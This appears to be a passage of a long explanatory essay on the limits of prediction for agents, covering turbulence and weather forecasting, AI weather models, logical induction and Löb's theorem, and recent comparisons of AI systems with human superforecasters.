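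Friction within the fluid smooths out the smallest eddies, and errors below that size grow at a constant exponential rate. The horizon formula therefore applies again, and in theory reducing the initial error can keep extending the horizon. But the errors grow too fast for this to be useful. By Valadão and colleagues' estimate, gaining one turnover time of the largest eddies in ordinary wind would require an initial error around $10^{13{,}700}$ times smaller than the wind speed, which is vastly smaller than the random motion of air molecules.

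This random motion also complicates the story that a butterfly's wingbeat can cause a tornado. In Valadão and colleagues' simulations, friction shrank disturbances that started out smaller than the smallest eddies, sometimes by several orders of magnitude, before they began to grow. By then, a disturbance might be indistinguishable from the random motion of the molecules.

### Can randomness survive when the noise disappears?

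Two specks of dust in turbulent air drift apart at a speed that grows with the cube root of the distance $r$ between them. In suitable units,

$$\frac{dr}{dt}=r^{1/3}.$$

Specks that start 0.001 apart take 1.485 units of time to reach a distance of 1, and those that start a millionth apart take 1.4999. If they start at exactly the same point, the equation has one solution in which they reach a distance of 1 after 1.5 units and another in which they stay together forever, and it doesn't determine which happens. In ordinary chaos, where the speed of separation is proportional to the distance itself, specks that start together can only stay together.

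Physicists call the corresponding behaviour of whole flows spontaneous stochasticity. The hypothesis is that as friction and random noise both shrink towards zero, the flow keeps a spread of possible futures, each with its own probability, even though the equations that remain contain no randomness.

This can happen only if the noise does not vanish too quickly. *Beyond chaos* (2025) explains that it was not obvious whether noise as weak as the jostling of molecules would be enough. Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues tested this in *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence* (2024), using values typical of air near the ground. The best simulations of the full equations only reach turbulence hundreds of thousands of times weaker than the wind's, so they used a shell model, which keeps a single number for the motion at each size of eddy.

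Bandak and colleagues ran the model many times from the same starting state, changing only the molecular noise. The runs diverged first in the smallest eddies, then in progressively larger ones. Their formula gives about two seconds for eddies 10 cm across to become completely different between runs, and about three and a half minutes for eddies 100 metres across. The differences in the larger eddies were 10,000 to 100,000 times greater than the noise could have caused there directly. The probabilities of the outcomes were the same whichever kind of noise started the divergence.

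It is still unknown whether real fluids behave this way. *Spontaneous stochasticity in the fluctuating Navier-Stokes equations on a logarithmic lattice* (2025) reports that nobody had yet tested the idea on the full three-dimensional equations, even numerically, and studies them on a simplified grid instead. If Bandak and colleagues are right, an agent with perfect instruments and unlimited computing power still could not predict what a gust will do a few minutes from now, because its instruments would have to track individual molecules.

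### Two weeks of weather

Weather can be predicted further ahead than gusts can, because storms and pressure systems are much larger and slower. The usual estimate of the limit is about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this figure to a 1966 report on an early computer model of the atmosphere, in which errors doubled every five days.

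Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, made a better estimate by comparing runs of the same model. They ran the European weather centre's model, with a grid of about 9 km, ten times from each of six dates, changing the starting conditions slightly each time. Any difference between runs therefore came from the starting conditions. In one set of runs, the starting differences were as large as the errors in present-day measurements, and in another they were a tenth as large. The smaller differences extended useful forecasts by up to five days, from about ten to about 15. A pair of runs with an American model on a 3 km grid gave consistent results.

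One of the test periods included a cold spell in northern Europe in January 2016. Fifteen days ahead, the runs with the smaller starting differences differed from each other almost as much as weather maps picked at random for that time of year. One of those runs predicted slightly warm weather for northern Europe.

The estimate assumes a perfect model. *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) acknowledges that better measurements alone would not deliver the extra five days. It also allows that the limit might change once grids become finer than about 1 km and models can fully simulate storm clouds.

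Showing that the horizon stops growing takes more than a single tenfold improvement. Selz and Craig's *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026) provides stronger evidence by reducing the starting differences in steps to a thousandth of today's errors. In a conventional physics-based model, the forecast time grew steadily over the first tenfold reduction. After that, each reduction helped less, and the forecast time levelled off at 12 to 13 days. The exact number depends on how much error is acceptable, but Lorenz's argument implies that the forecast time should level off.

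### AI forecasts without the butterfly

AI weather models learn from decades of past weather instead of solving the equations of physics. They now match or beat conventional forecasts by many measures, using a tiny fraction of the computing power. In *Can artificial intelligence-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) found that one such model, Pangu-Weather, completely failed to reproduce the rapid early growth of tiny errors. If the atmosphere behaved as the model does, better measurements could extend forecasts without limit.

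Selz and Craig tested six AI models in their 2026 study, and none reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way. In the most detailed conventional simulation, the energy of a tiny difference in the winds grew about 100,000-fold within 12 hours, mainly where storms were producing rain. Some AI models showed no such burst. Others showed faster growth, but it came from numerical noise, probably rounding errors on graphics chips. In two of these models, the faster growth disappeared when Selz and Craig ran them on ordinary processors.

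*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined four AI models that each produce a range of possible forecasts. In all four, the uncertainty spread from smaller to larger scales as it should, but the models did not reproduce the fast early growth at small scales well. The test used only one starting date.

*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model forecasts well for the same reason that it misses this basic feature of the atmosphere. The training data leave out small, fast motions, so a model learns their average effect on large weather systems without learning how quickly they amplify errors.

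They tested this on a toy atmosphere with eight slow quantities and 256 fast ones. A neural network that saw everything, at every time step, reproduced a butterfly-like effect. One that saw only the slow quantities, at longer intervals, did not, but its forecasts of those quantities were about seven times better. Pangu-Weather showed a similar trade-off. The version that advances 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version that advances one hour at a time had error growth more like a real butterfly effect, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. (Some of that growth may be artificial, because the one-hour version also produced more small-scale variation than its training data contain.)

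The lack of a butterfly effect in AI weather models seems to do little harm to ordinary forecasts, because today's measurement errors have a much larger effect. It matters more when someone uses an AI model to find out how predictable the atmosphere is.

### Skill past 30 days

Vonich and Hakim's results seem to break the two-week limit. They used GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, to make forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020. For each one, they repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions until the forecast matched the weather that had followed as closely as possible. On average, this cut the error at ten days by 86%. In a set of 61 cases adjusted to fit 32 days of weather, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and measurably better than the unadjusted ones for 33 days.

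Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because choosing the starting conditions required knowing the next month's weather. Fitting known results proves little when the starting conditions can be chosen freely enough. For example, anyone who has seen 30 coin flips can write down a number between 0 and 1 whose binary digits list the results. A rule that repeatedly doubles the number and drops the whole part will then "predict" every flip.

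Vonich and Hakim had much less freedom than that. They could adjust only about 16 values for every 1,000 they had to match, and their adjustments were about the size of ordinary measurement errors. On average, the adjustments also strengthened tropical air circulation, and other evidence suggests that the original data underestimate its strength. The adjustments may therefore have corrected some real errors in the measurements.

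But the starting conditions also compensated for faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Both models also lack the rapid growth of small errors that is supposed to cause the two-week limit, so it is unsurprising that they can forecast beyond it when given good enough starting conditions.

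Vonich and Hakim draw a different conclusion because their forecasts followed the real atmosphere for a month, which they think would be hard to explain unless its large-scale patterns were predictable for at least that long. In that case, small-scale errors might have little effect on large weather systems, and it would be correct for the AI models to leave them out. Selz and Craig consider conventional models more reliable on this question, because the AI models give conflicting results and are physically inconsistent in several ways.

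The result shows that a model can follow a month of real weather from a starting state close to the measured one, but not that anyone could find that state in advance. Vonich and Hakim suggest running their starting conditions in a conventional model, which would be a more independent test. Even if they are right about the atmosphere and the horizon is longer than two weeks, it might still be finite.

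### Exact knowledge is not always enough

An agent that knew the exact starting state of an ordinary chaotic system could calculate its state at any later time. But for some systems, no program can answer every question about what will eventually happen, even with perfect knowledge of the rule and the starting state.

The doubling rule for coin flips reads off the digits of its starting number one by one. A slightly more elaborate rule can run a computer program. If the program's memory is a row of 0s and 1s and the program works on one position at a time, the digits to the left of that position can be written as one number and the digits to the right as another. Moving one place to the right shifts the first digit of the second number to the front of the first, which roughly halves the first number and doubles the second. The two numbers are the coordinates of a point in a square, so a fixed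 rule for moving the point can carry out any program.

If the rule sends the point to a marked corner whenever the program stops, deciding whether the point will ever reach that corner is the halting problem, which no program can solve for every starting point.

Real objects can't store a program this way for long. In a square one metre wide, a random shift of an atom's width would scramble nearly every binary digit beyond about the 33rd. Noise is therefore likely to make such a point unpredictable long before undecidability matters.

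Ganguly argues that an agent also has no way to calculate its own prediction horizon that works for every chaotic system, though he only sketches a proof. For a particular system, an agent can estimate its horizon by comparing its past forecasts with what happened. This is how meteorologists know that their forecasts are useful for about ten days.

### What an agent can still do

Averages often remain predictable when exact states do not. Nobody can say in January whether it will rain in London on 5 July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. In Bandak and colleagues' simulations, the probabilities were predictable although the individual flows were not. Averaging many forecasts also cancels some of their random errors. Vonich and Hakim cite a study in which averaging extended some forecasting skill to about 23 days.

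An agent that can keep measuring doesn't need a long forecast. An agent whose camera locates the pinball to within 0.01 mm can predict its path for only four or five bounces. But if the agent measures the ball again after every bounce, it never has to predict more than the next one.

Another option is to avoid the chaos. Heninger points out that professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers, then aim for ramps that earn many points and return the ball to them. They score mostly in parts of the table where they can predict the ball's motion. He suspects that designers make some ramps release extra balls to reintroduce the chaos.

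Small nudges can also keep a chaotic system on a path it would otherwise leave. A pinball could in theory bounce straight back and forth between two disks forever, but the slightest error sends it off this path after a few bounces. Suppose a device measures the ball's position after each bounce to within 0.01 mm and nudges it back towards the line. If the error grows fivefold between corrections, the ball drifts only about 0.05 mm, and a nudge of that size would return it. The device has to measure and act before the error exceeds the largest nudge it can give.

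Steering the weather in the same way would require measurements and nudges over vast areas, repeated before the errors grew too large. A single nudge would probably change the weather a month later, but nobody could predict how or use it to produce a chosen result.

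## Can an agent know everything that follows from what it believes?

The definition of π determines its 87,653rd digit, so an agent that wants to know the digit only has to calculate it. Better instruments wouldn't help, though they would improve a weather forecast. Before calculating the digit, a sensible agent would give each of the ten possibilities a probability of about 10%, which ordinary probability theory doesn't allow.

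### Certain of every theorem

Under the rules of probability, if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit really is a 7. That fact follows from the rules of arithmetic alone, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. An agent that obeys the rules of probability must therefore be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. In general, it must be certain of every theorem, however long its shortest proof is. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience. The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950.

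The usual argument for the rules of probability requires the same thing. The argument is that an agent that breaks the rules will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose an agent sells, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the digit is a 7. A bookmaker who has already calculated the digit knows whether to buy the ticket, and can't lose. To be safe from every such bookmaker, the agent would have to know every logical fact that any of them knows.

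*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes uncertainty about the world from logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has. Its example is a computer running a known program. An agent may be unsure of the output because the input was determined by a coin toss it didn't see, and then only looking at the coin will help. Or it may know the input but not have had time to work out what the program does with it. This second uncertainty is logical, and the agent can reduce it by thinking, without new observations. A chess player who wonders whether White can force a win has only logical uncertainty, while a poker player has both kinds.

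One could let an agent ignore implications it hasn't yet proved, but that doesn't determine what probability the agent should give a statement before proving it.

### A market in mathematical statements

Logical induction treats an agent's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays a dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. The agent has to trade at the prices it posts. Each day it receives a few more theorems from a slow, reliable source, which Garrabrant and colleagues compare to a community of mathematicians adding machine-checked proofs to a database.

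Suppose the agent priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader bought one share a day. Once the source publishes the theorem, each share is worth a dollar but still costs 50 cents, so the trader's profit grows without limit. The most the trader ever risked is what it spent on shares before publication. A trader exploits the market if it can make unlimited profit at limited risk.

Traders can also profit from statements that nobody will ever settle. Suppose the source publishes a proof that at least one of two statements is true, but neither has a proof of its own. If their prices are 20 and 30 cents, a trader can buy ten shares of each for $5 in total, and the shares together are worth at least $10.

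An agent meets the logical induction criterion if no trader with an efficient strategy can exploit it. "Efficient" means the same as in the definition of P, with the day number as the problem size. Without this restriction, a trader could calculate every answer before the agent did.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can meet the criterion. For any trader, there are prices at which it has nothing to gain by trading. The program combines the possible traders into one, adding more each day, and posts such prices for the combined trader.

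### Why a distant digit costs 10 cents

We consider a sequence of statements, one for each day, that a particular digit of π is a 7. The positions of the digits grow so fast that nobody can calculate a digit until long after its day. We also assume that a tenth of these digits are 7s and that no efficient method can pick out a group with a higher or lower share of 7s.

If the agent kept pricing these statements at 15 cents, a trader could sell shares. Each sale would bring in 15 cents and cost a dollar one time in ten, for an average profit of 5 cents. To limit its risk, the trader could start with $100, risk 1% of its money on each digit and wait for the result before selling again. It could never lose more than its $100. If exactly a tenth of the digits were 7s, it would have about $180 after 1,000 digits and about $34,000 after 10,000. The trader might have to wait billions of days between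 sales, but the market never closes, so its profit can grow without limit.

At a price of 6 cents, the trader would buy instead and make 4 cents a share on average. Ten cents is the only price at which the trader has nothing to gain, so an agent that meets the criterion must end up pricing new statements of this kind at close to 10 cents. If somebody found a fast way to calculate the digits, traders could use it, and prices would have to move towards a dollar for digits that are 7 and towards zero for the rest.

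Even correct probabilities can look wrong for a long time. Suppose a million statements all depend on whether a single distant digit is even. The right probability for each is 50%, but they will turn out either all true or all false.

### Ahead of the proofs

The arguments for the criterion's many consequences take the same form: if an agent's prices ignored a pattern, a trader who noticed it would get rich. For example, the price of every statement settles toward a fixed value, because otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high. In the limit, the prices obey the ordinary rules of probability, with theorems at a dollar, contradictions at zero, and statements that the axioms leave undecided somewhere in between.

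Garrabrant and colleagues call an agent that meets the criterion a logical inductor. Such an agent also learns patterns before anyone can prove them. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no proof covers all its inputs. Running it on one input proves the pattern only for that input. After seeing enough results, a logical inductor becomes nearly certain that the output for each new input will be 0, 1 or 2, long before the program finishes. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas to start trusting the others.

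This applies to the halting problem too. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) consider a list of programs that never stop and that an efficient algorithm can generate. A logical inductor may never learn that these programs run forever, but it does learn to assign a low probability to their stopping within a million steps, or any other computable number of steps. Turing's theorem therefore does not rule out good probabilities about whether programs stop.

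A statement can be about the price the agent gives it. Suppose a statement is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. At 40 cents it is true, so traders profit by buying it, and at 60 cents it is false, so they profit by selling. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would be stable. The criterion therefore counts only traders whose orders change gradually with the price, so there is always a price at which they neither buy nor sell. The prices of such statements approach 50 cents, much as a reflective oracle answers a paradoxical question with a fair coin flip.

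Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses computing power inefficiently and doesn't select which questions to work on. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, and the known bounds on how long that takes are weak. A logical inductor could assign absurd probabilities to the distant digits of π for a trillion years and still meet the logical induction criterion. The result is best read as a proof that a program can, in principle, have reasonable beliefs about mathematics it hasn't worked out.

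### Why an agent can't prove that its own proofs are sound

An agent that acts only on proof might want to prove that its own reasoning never leads to a false conclusion. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out. If a program can list a set of axioms, and the axioms are strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, then they prove "if S is provable, then S is true" only for statements S that they also prove.

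To see why, suppose the axioms prove "if S is provable, then S is true". Gödel showed how to write statements that refer to themselves, so we can write a statement C that means "if C is provable, then S is true".

1. If C is provable, then so is S. A proof of C can be checked, which proves that C is provable, and S follows from that together with C.
2. By our supposition, S is true if it is provable. So if C is provable, S is true.
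3. That is exactly what C means, so we have just proved C.
4. Since C is provable, step 1 gives a proof of S.

Now let S be "1 = 2". If the axioms proved "if 1 = 2 is provable, then 1 = 2", they would prove that 1 = 2. A consistent set of axioms therefore can't prove that everything it proves is true, or even that it is consistent.

Suppose a robot acts only after proving that the action won't start a fire, and it wants to build a second robot that uses the same axioms and follows the same rule. It can't foresee everything the second robot will do, so it needs a general argument that the second robot will never start a fire. The obvious argument is that the second robot will act only after proving an action safe, and whatever the axioms prove is true. But by Löb's theorem, the first robot can prove "if this action is provably safe, then it is safe" only for actions that it can already prove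 safe. It would therefore have to check every future action of the second robot in advance. It has the same problem when deciding whether to trust its future self.

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. They wanted agents that approve building very similar agents, which in turn approve building more of the same kind, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

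A robot can get around the obstacle by giving each successor weaker axioms. A robot whose axioms include "everything that arithmetic proves is true" can trust a successor that uses only arithmetic. A robot with 100 such layers of trust can start a line of 100 successors, each with one layer fewer than the one before. The final successor has only arithmetic and can't approve a successor with equally strong axioms.

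The robot's reasoning may still be sound despite this obstacle, and an outside party with stronger axioms may be able to prove that it is.

Software for checking proofs runs into the same limit. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write proofs that a computer can check. Its creator describes a new checker, con-leche, in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). Anthropic's Claude models wrote con-leche and proved it consistent under close human supervision. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker, but it assumes that a certain version of set theory is consistent. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) notes that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when standard set theory, plus an axiom that provides infinitely many extremely large infinite numbers, is consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because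 if Lean proved its own logic consistent without one, that logic would be inconsistent.

### Trust without proof

Logical inductors have a weaker kind of self-trust, based on high probability instead of proof. If a logical inductor learns that it will assign a statement a probability above 80% on some later day, it will assign the statement a probability of about 80% or more today. As Garrabrant and colleagues explain, this holds only eventually and only if the information about the later probability is slightly imprecise. With exact information, it would fail for the statement "I will assign this statement a probability below 80% on that day", because an agent that knew the later probability would be above 80% would also know that the statement was false.

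This is more than expecting one's future beliefs to be right on average. An agent might give a statement a 50% probability today, but expect that tomorrow it will learn whether the statement is true and then believe the opposite. Its average forecast of tomorrow's probability would still be 50%, but it wouldn't trust itself. A logical inductor also comes to trust its axioms in a limited way. If they are consistent, it becomes nearly certain that they won't produce a contradiction within any number of steps that a program can calculate.

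The theorem applies to later versions of the same algorithm, which have had longer to think. It doesn't establish when an agent should trust a different algorithm. In his 2024 post *Seeking Collaborators*, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski calls self-trust the bottleneck for avoiding harmful self-modification. One reply in the comments gives up on the Löbian approach because probabilistic results look strong enough and need less suspicious-looking solutions. These results still have a gap, since an agent may not know what its later self will choose. *Tiling Without Omniscience* shows that, in one theorem of this type, any error in that knowledge carries over in full to the guarantee. Demski offers a research project through the training programme MATS that uses one logical inductor to represent human scientific and philosophical progress and another to represent AI progress, to study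 when one should trust the other.

### What AI settled in 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread, is the first example of an uncertain conjecture in Garrabrant and colleagues' 2016 paper. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. Its 17 million lines of Lean probably exceed all the Lean that people have ever written (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The next day, the volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library certified the proof after several independent checkers, including con-leche, had accepted it (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

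*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Anyone who accepted those axioms was therefore already committed to the Riemann hypothesis without knowing it. Thinking removed the uncertainty, with no new observation of the world. OpenAI had likewise solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions, in September, as Computational Complexity reported at the time.

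These successes show how much logical uncertainty further reasoning can remove. Mistakes in proofs are also largely avoidable. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of which included some Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that three papers without such code were retracted because of a sign error.

Checkers can have bugs too. In July, a repository appeared with an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), de Moura explains that the false proof got past Lean's main checker through one bug and past an outdated version of an independent checker through another. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after someone reported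 the bug in the main checker. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner describes how a spate of such bugs led him to build con-leche.

More reasoning can't settle everything, however. By Gödel's theorem, Lean's axioms leave some statements undecided, including the consistency of Lean's own logic, and adding more axioms will always leave others undecided. No general method can tell which open questions are undecidable and which only need a better idea, as P versus NP may.

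Some of these statements leave a logical inductor with a permanent error. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the axioms can neither prove nor disprove it, it must be true, because a computer that kept checking even numbers would eventually find any counterexample, which would disprove it. A logical inductor would still settle on a price below a dollar. If that price were 90 cents, its Brier score for the statement would be 0.01, and further reasoning from the same axioms would not lower it. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no program can have consistent beliefs in the limit and also approach certainty in every general claim whose examples are all true.

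Most decisions don't depend on such statements. An engineer may want to know whether a lift's control program will ever freeze, but they only need to know that it won't freeze in the next 50 years. If the program's inputs are known, the obstacle to finding this out is the amount of computation required, not Gödel's theorem.

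## Do the limits leave much room above human performance?

How far an AI could outperform people at a task depends on the headroom, the gap between the best human performance and the best performance possible. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares three games. Tic-tac-toe has no headroom, because almost everyone learns as a child how to force a draw. Chess had plenty, and computers have played better than the best humans since 1997. Pinball has little, because no player, however intelligent, can predict the ball after a few bounces.

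If the skills that would give an AI power over people are more like pinball, where unpredictability limits how well any player can do, than like chess, even an enormously intelligent system might have only a small advantage.

### The case for low ceilings

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that chaos leaves little room above human performance in some important skills. Planning requires an agent to predict the effects of its actions, and in a chaotic system extra intelligence lets it predict only slightly further ahead. They think chaos in the brain probably makes some human behaviour impossible to predict, which would make people harder to manipulate. They also accept that many other tasks leave ample room to exceed human performance.

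Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that there is little room above human performance, citing Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They infer that intelligence matters less in jobs with long time horizons, where detailed prediction fails and people rely on rules of thumb. If so, an AI running a company might make no better long-term decisions than a human chief executive with AI advisers. AI Impacts offers another explanation for the data. If chief executives also need charisma, companies may accept somewhat less intelligence to get it. Finding good rules of thumb is difficult too, so intelligence could still help where detailed prediction is impossible.

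The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most testable version of the claim in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to far outperform people at relatively few real-world tasks. They predict that it will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think human error at both tasks is already close to the irreducible minimum.

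Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this error to chance in the events themselves. But the minimum error also depends on what the forecaster knows. An AI that read every local newspaper in a country before an election might have a lower minimum than a person who read three. Narayanan and Kapoor also give no figure for "meaningfully" and are unsure how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration, where people's stated probabilities don't match how often events happen.

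### Level with the superforecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent years collecting experts' political and economic predictions and found them barely more accurate than random guessing. He later identified a small group of much better forecasters, whom he called superforecasters. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) recounts this history and describes how researchers now use superforecasters to judge AI.

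Tetlock is president of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs an ongoing test called ForecastBench. Each round has 500 questions about the future, half from public data such as share prices and half from prediction markets and forecasting websites. For comparison, 39 superforecasters made forecasts in July 2024.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, searches for news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model analyse their reasoning. If this system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, in the same direction, about 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind,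 the figure was 14% to 16%. These results are consistent with equal accuracy but do not prove it.

In an earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the institute found that the best model's Brier score was 0.017 worse than the superforecasters', a gap equal to about a year of AI progress. It expected AI to match the superforecasters around November 2026.

On ForecastBench's index, a forecaster who always says 50% scores 50, and one who is always certain and always right scores 100. By October, according to Harford, superforecasters scored 68.9 and the best specialised AI systems scored 68.8. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and language models without special preparation scored just over 61.

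It is tempting to read the 31 points between the superforecasters and 100 as headroom. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, gives the formula behind the index, which apart from an adjustment for the difficulty of the questions is

$$\text{index}=100\left(1-\sqrt{\text{Brier score}}\right).$$

Even an agent that knows the exact bias of the 70% coin has an average Brier score of 0.21, which gives an index of only about 54. The best possible score on ForecastBench likewise depends on how much chance its questions involve, which nobody knows.

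### Forecasters who can see the market price

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the result in *Not So Fast*, objecting that the institute compared the latest AI systems with human forecasts from two years earlier. The people and the machines answered different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that the institute itself says becomes less reliable over time. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although research has found that teams do better than individuals. Some of the questions, such as whether Lionel Messi would score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo, are unlike the ones that governments and companies ask.

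Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. For each market question, ForecastBench gives forecasters the market's probability from ten days before their forecasts are due. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Dominus found that the institute's own test models scored 51.5 on market questions without the price, barely better than always forecasting 50%. With the price, they scored 68.1, but they would have scored 70.9 by copying it unchanged.

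Dominus then compared 527 entries with the market. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did reliably better after a correction for the number of tests, which is necessary because a few of 527 entries would look skilled by luck alone. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to reliably beating the market. Cassi's Brier score was 0.022 better than the market's, and the superforecasters' was 0.017 better on 57 questions. Both differences would be significant if they were the only ones tested. Dominus considers it fair to test them separately because others had singled them out before the analysis.

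Dominus describes the test as a comparison with the price the forecasters saw, but the scores use the market's price ten days later, when forecasts were due. News during those ten days improved the market's Brier score from 0.0843 to 0.0767. Both leading entries therefore had to beat a more accurate price than the one they were given, which makes it more likely that they added something of their own (unless they looked up the newer price).

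*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) reports that leading models added almost no information to market prices over 25 rounds of ForecastBench, while superforecasters added far more, though human forecasts were available for only one round.

Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test that compared an AI system with markets and superforecasters on US interest rate decisions. The AI did about as well as the market, whose prices it relied on heavily. Shortly before a rate cut in September 2025, superforecasters put its probability at 100%, the market was in the low 90s, and the AI had at one point been below 90%. The superforecasters were right, but one such success is weak evidence, because a correct forecast of 100% beats one of 92% by only 0.0064 in Brier score.

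### Professionals against bots

Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids an outdated human baseline by holding new contests between people and bots. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the spring 2026 contest, in which ten professional forecasters and the bots answered the same 99 questions. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another, while the bots had 90 minutes and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus combined the ten professionals' forecasts, and separately combined those of the ten best bots. It chose those bots by their results on other questions, so that lucky guesses on the shared questions couldn't affect which bots were selected.

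If the professionals gave a probability $p$ to what actually happened and the bots gave it $b$, the bots' score for a yes-or-no question is

$$100\ln\frac{b}{p}.$$

An average of −20 corresponds to professionals giving 73% to outcomes that the bots gave 60%, and an average of −0.26 corresponds to professionals giving those outcomes 60.16%.

| Contest | Bots' average score against professionals |
|---|---|
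| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest figure is from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which Metaculus's analyst published on 1 December. The bot team's and the professional team's scores differed by 0.26 points. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large 93.5% of the time (p = 0.935). But the measurement is imprecise. The p-value implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so the bots could really have been about six points better or worse than the professionals. In a ranking of individuals, four professionals beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

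This contest tests Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction better than ForecastBench does, because its human forecasters are a trained team who can talk to one another. It is still an imperfect test, since the questions also cover topics such as petrol prices and car sales. When the essay appeared, the bots were nearly 20 points behind the professionals. They have since caught up but haven't clearly overtaken them, so the prediction has held so far.

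People and bots also compete in the Metaculus Cup. Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that humans took the top two places in the most recent cup, and a bot from the company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August 2026 a bot was leading the summer cup and bots held half of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

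A cup has only about fifty questions, so luck strongly affects the rankings. A bot's standing also depends on which people are counted. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots placed 33rd among 1,130 people in the spring cup, in the top 3%. Among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, it was also 33rd, which is in the bottom half.

### A ceiling or a crossing?

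Equal scores could mean that people and machines have both reached the best possible performance. They could also mean that AI is only briefly at human level and will go on to do much better.

The trend in later results should eventually distinguish these cases. Metaculus's bots gained nearly 19 points between mid-2025 and spring 2026, but only about one more by the summer. Progress would slow like this near a ceiling, but the margin of error is six points, so the bots may also have kept improving without a detectable change in their scores.

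Another test is whether equally good forecasters agree. Two agents that make the best possible use of the same information will give the same probability. If they often give different ones, at least one of them can improve, and averaging their forecasts shows by how much. Suppose one gives an event a probability $a$ and the other gives it $b$. Whatever happens, the Brier score of the averaged forecast is better than the average of their two scores by exactly

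$$\frac{(a-b)^2}{4}.$$

For forecasts of 60% and 80%, the gain is 0.01, more than half the 0.017 gap that once separated the best model from the superforecasters.

In Metaculus's spring contest, a team of the two best bots did better than the best bot alone, so even that bot had not reached the limit. Teams of up to ten bots did about as well as the pair, and larger teams did worse. A team of professionals and bots would be a better test of how much room there is above human performance. If it clearly beat both the professionals' team and the bots' team, it would show that such room exists, even though the bots alone had not shown it.

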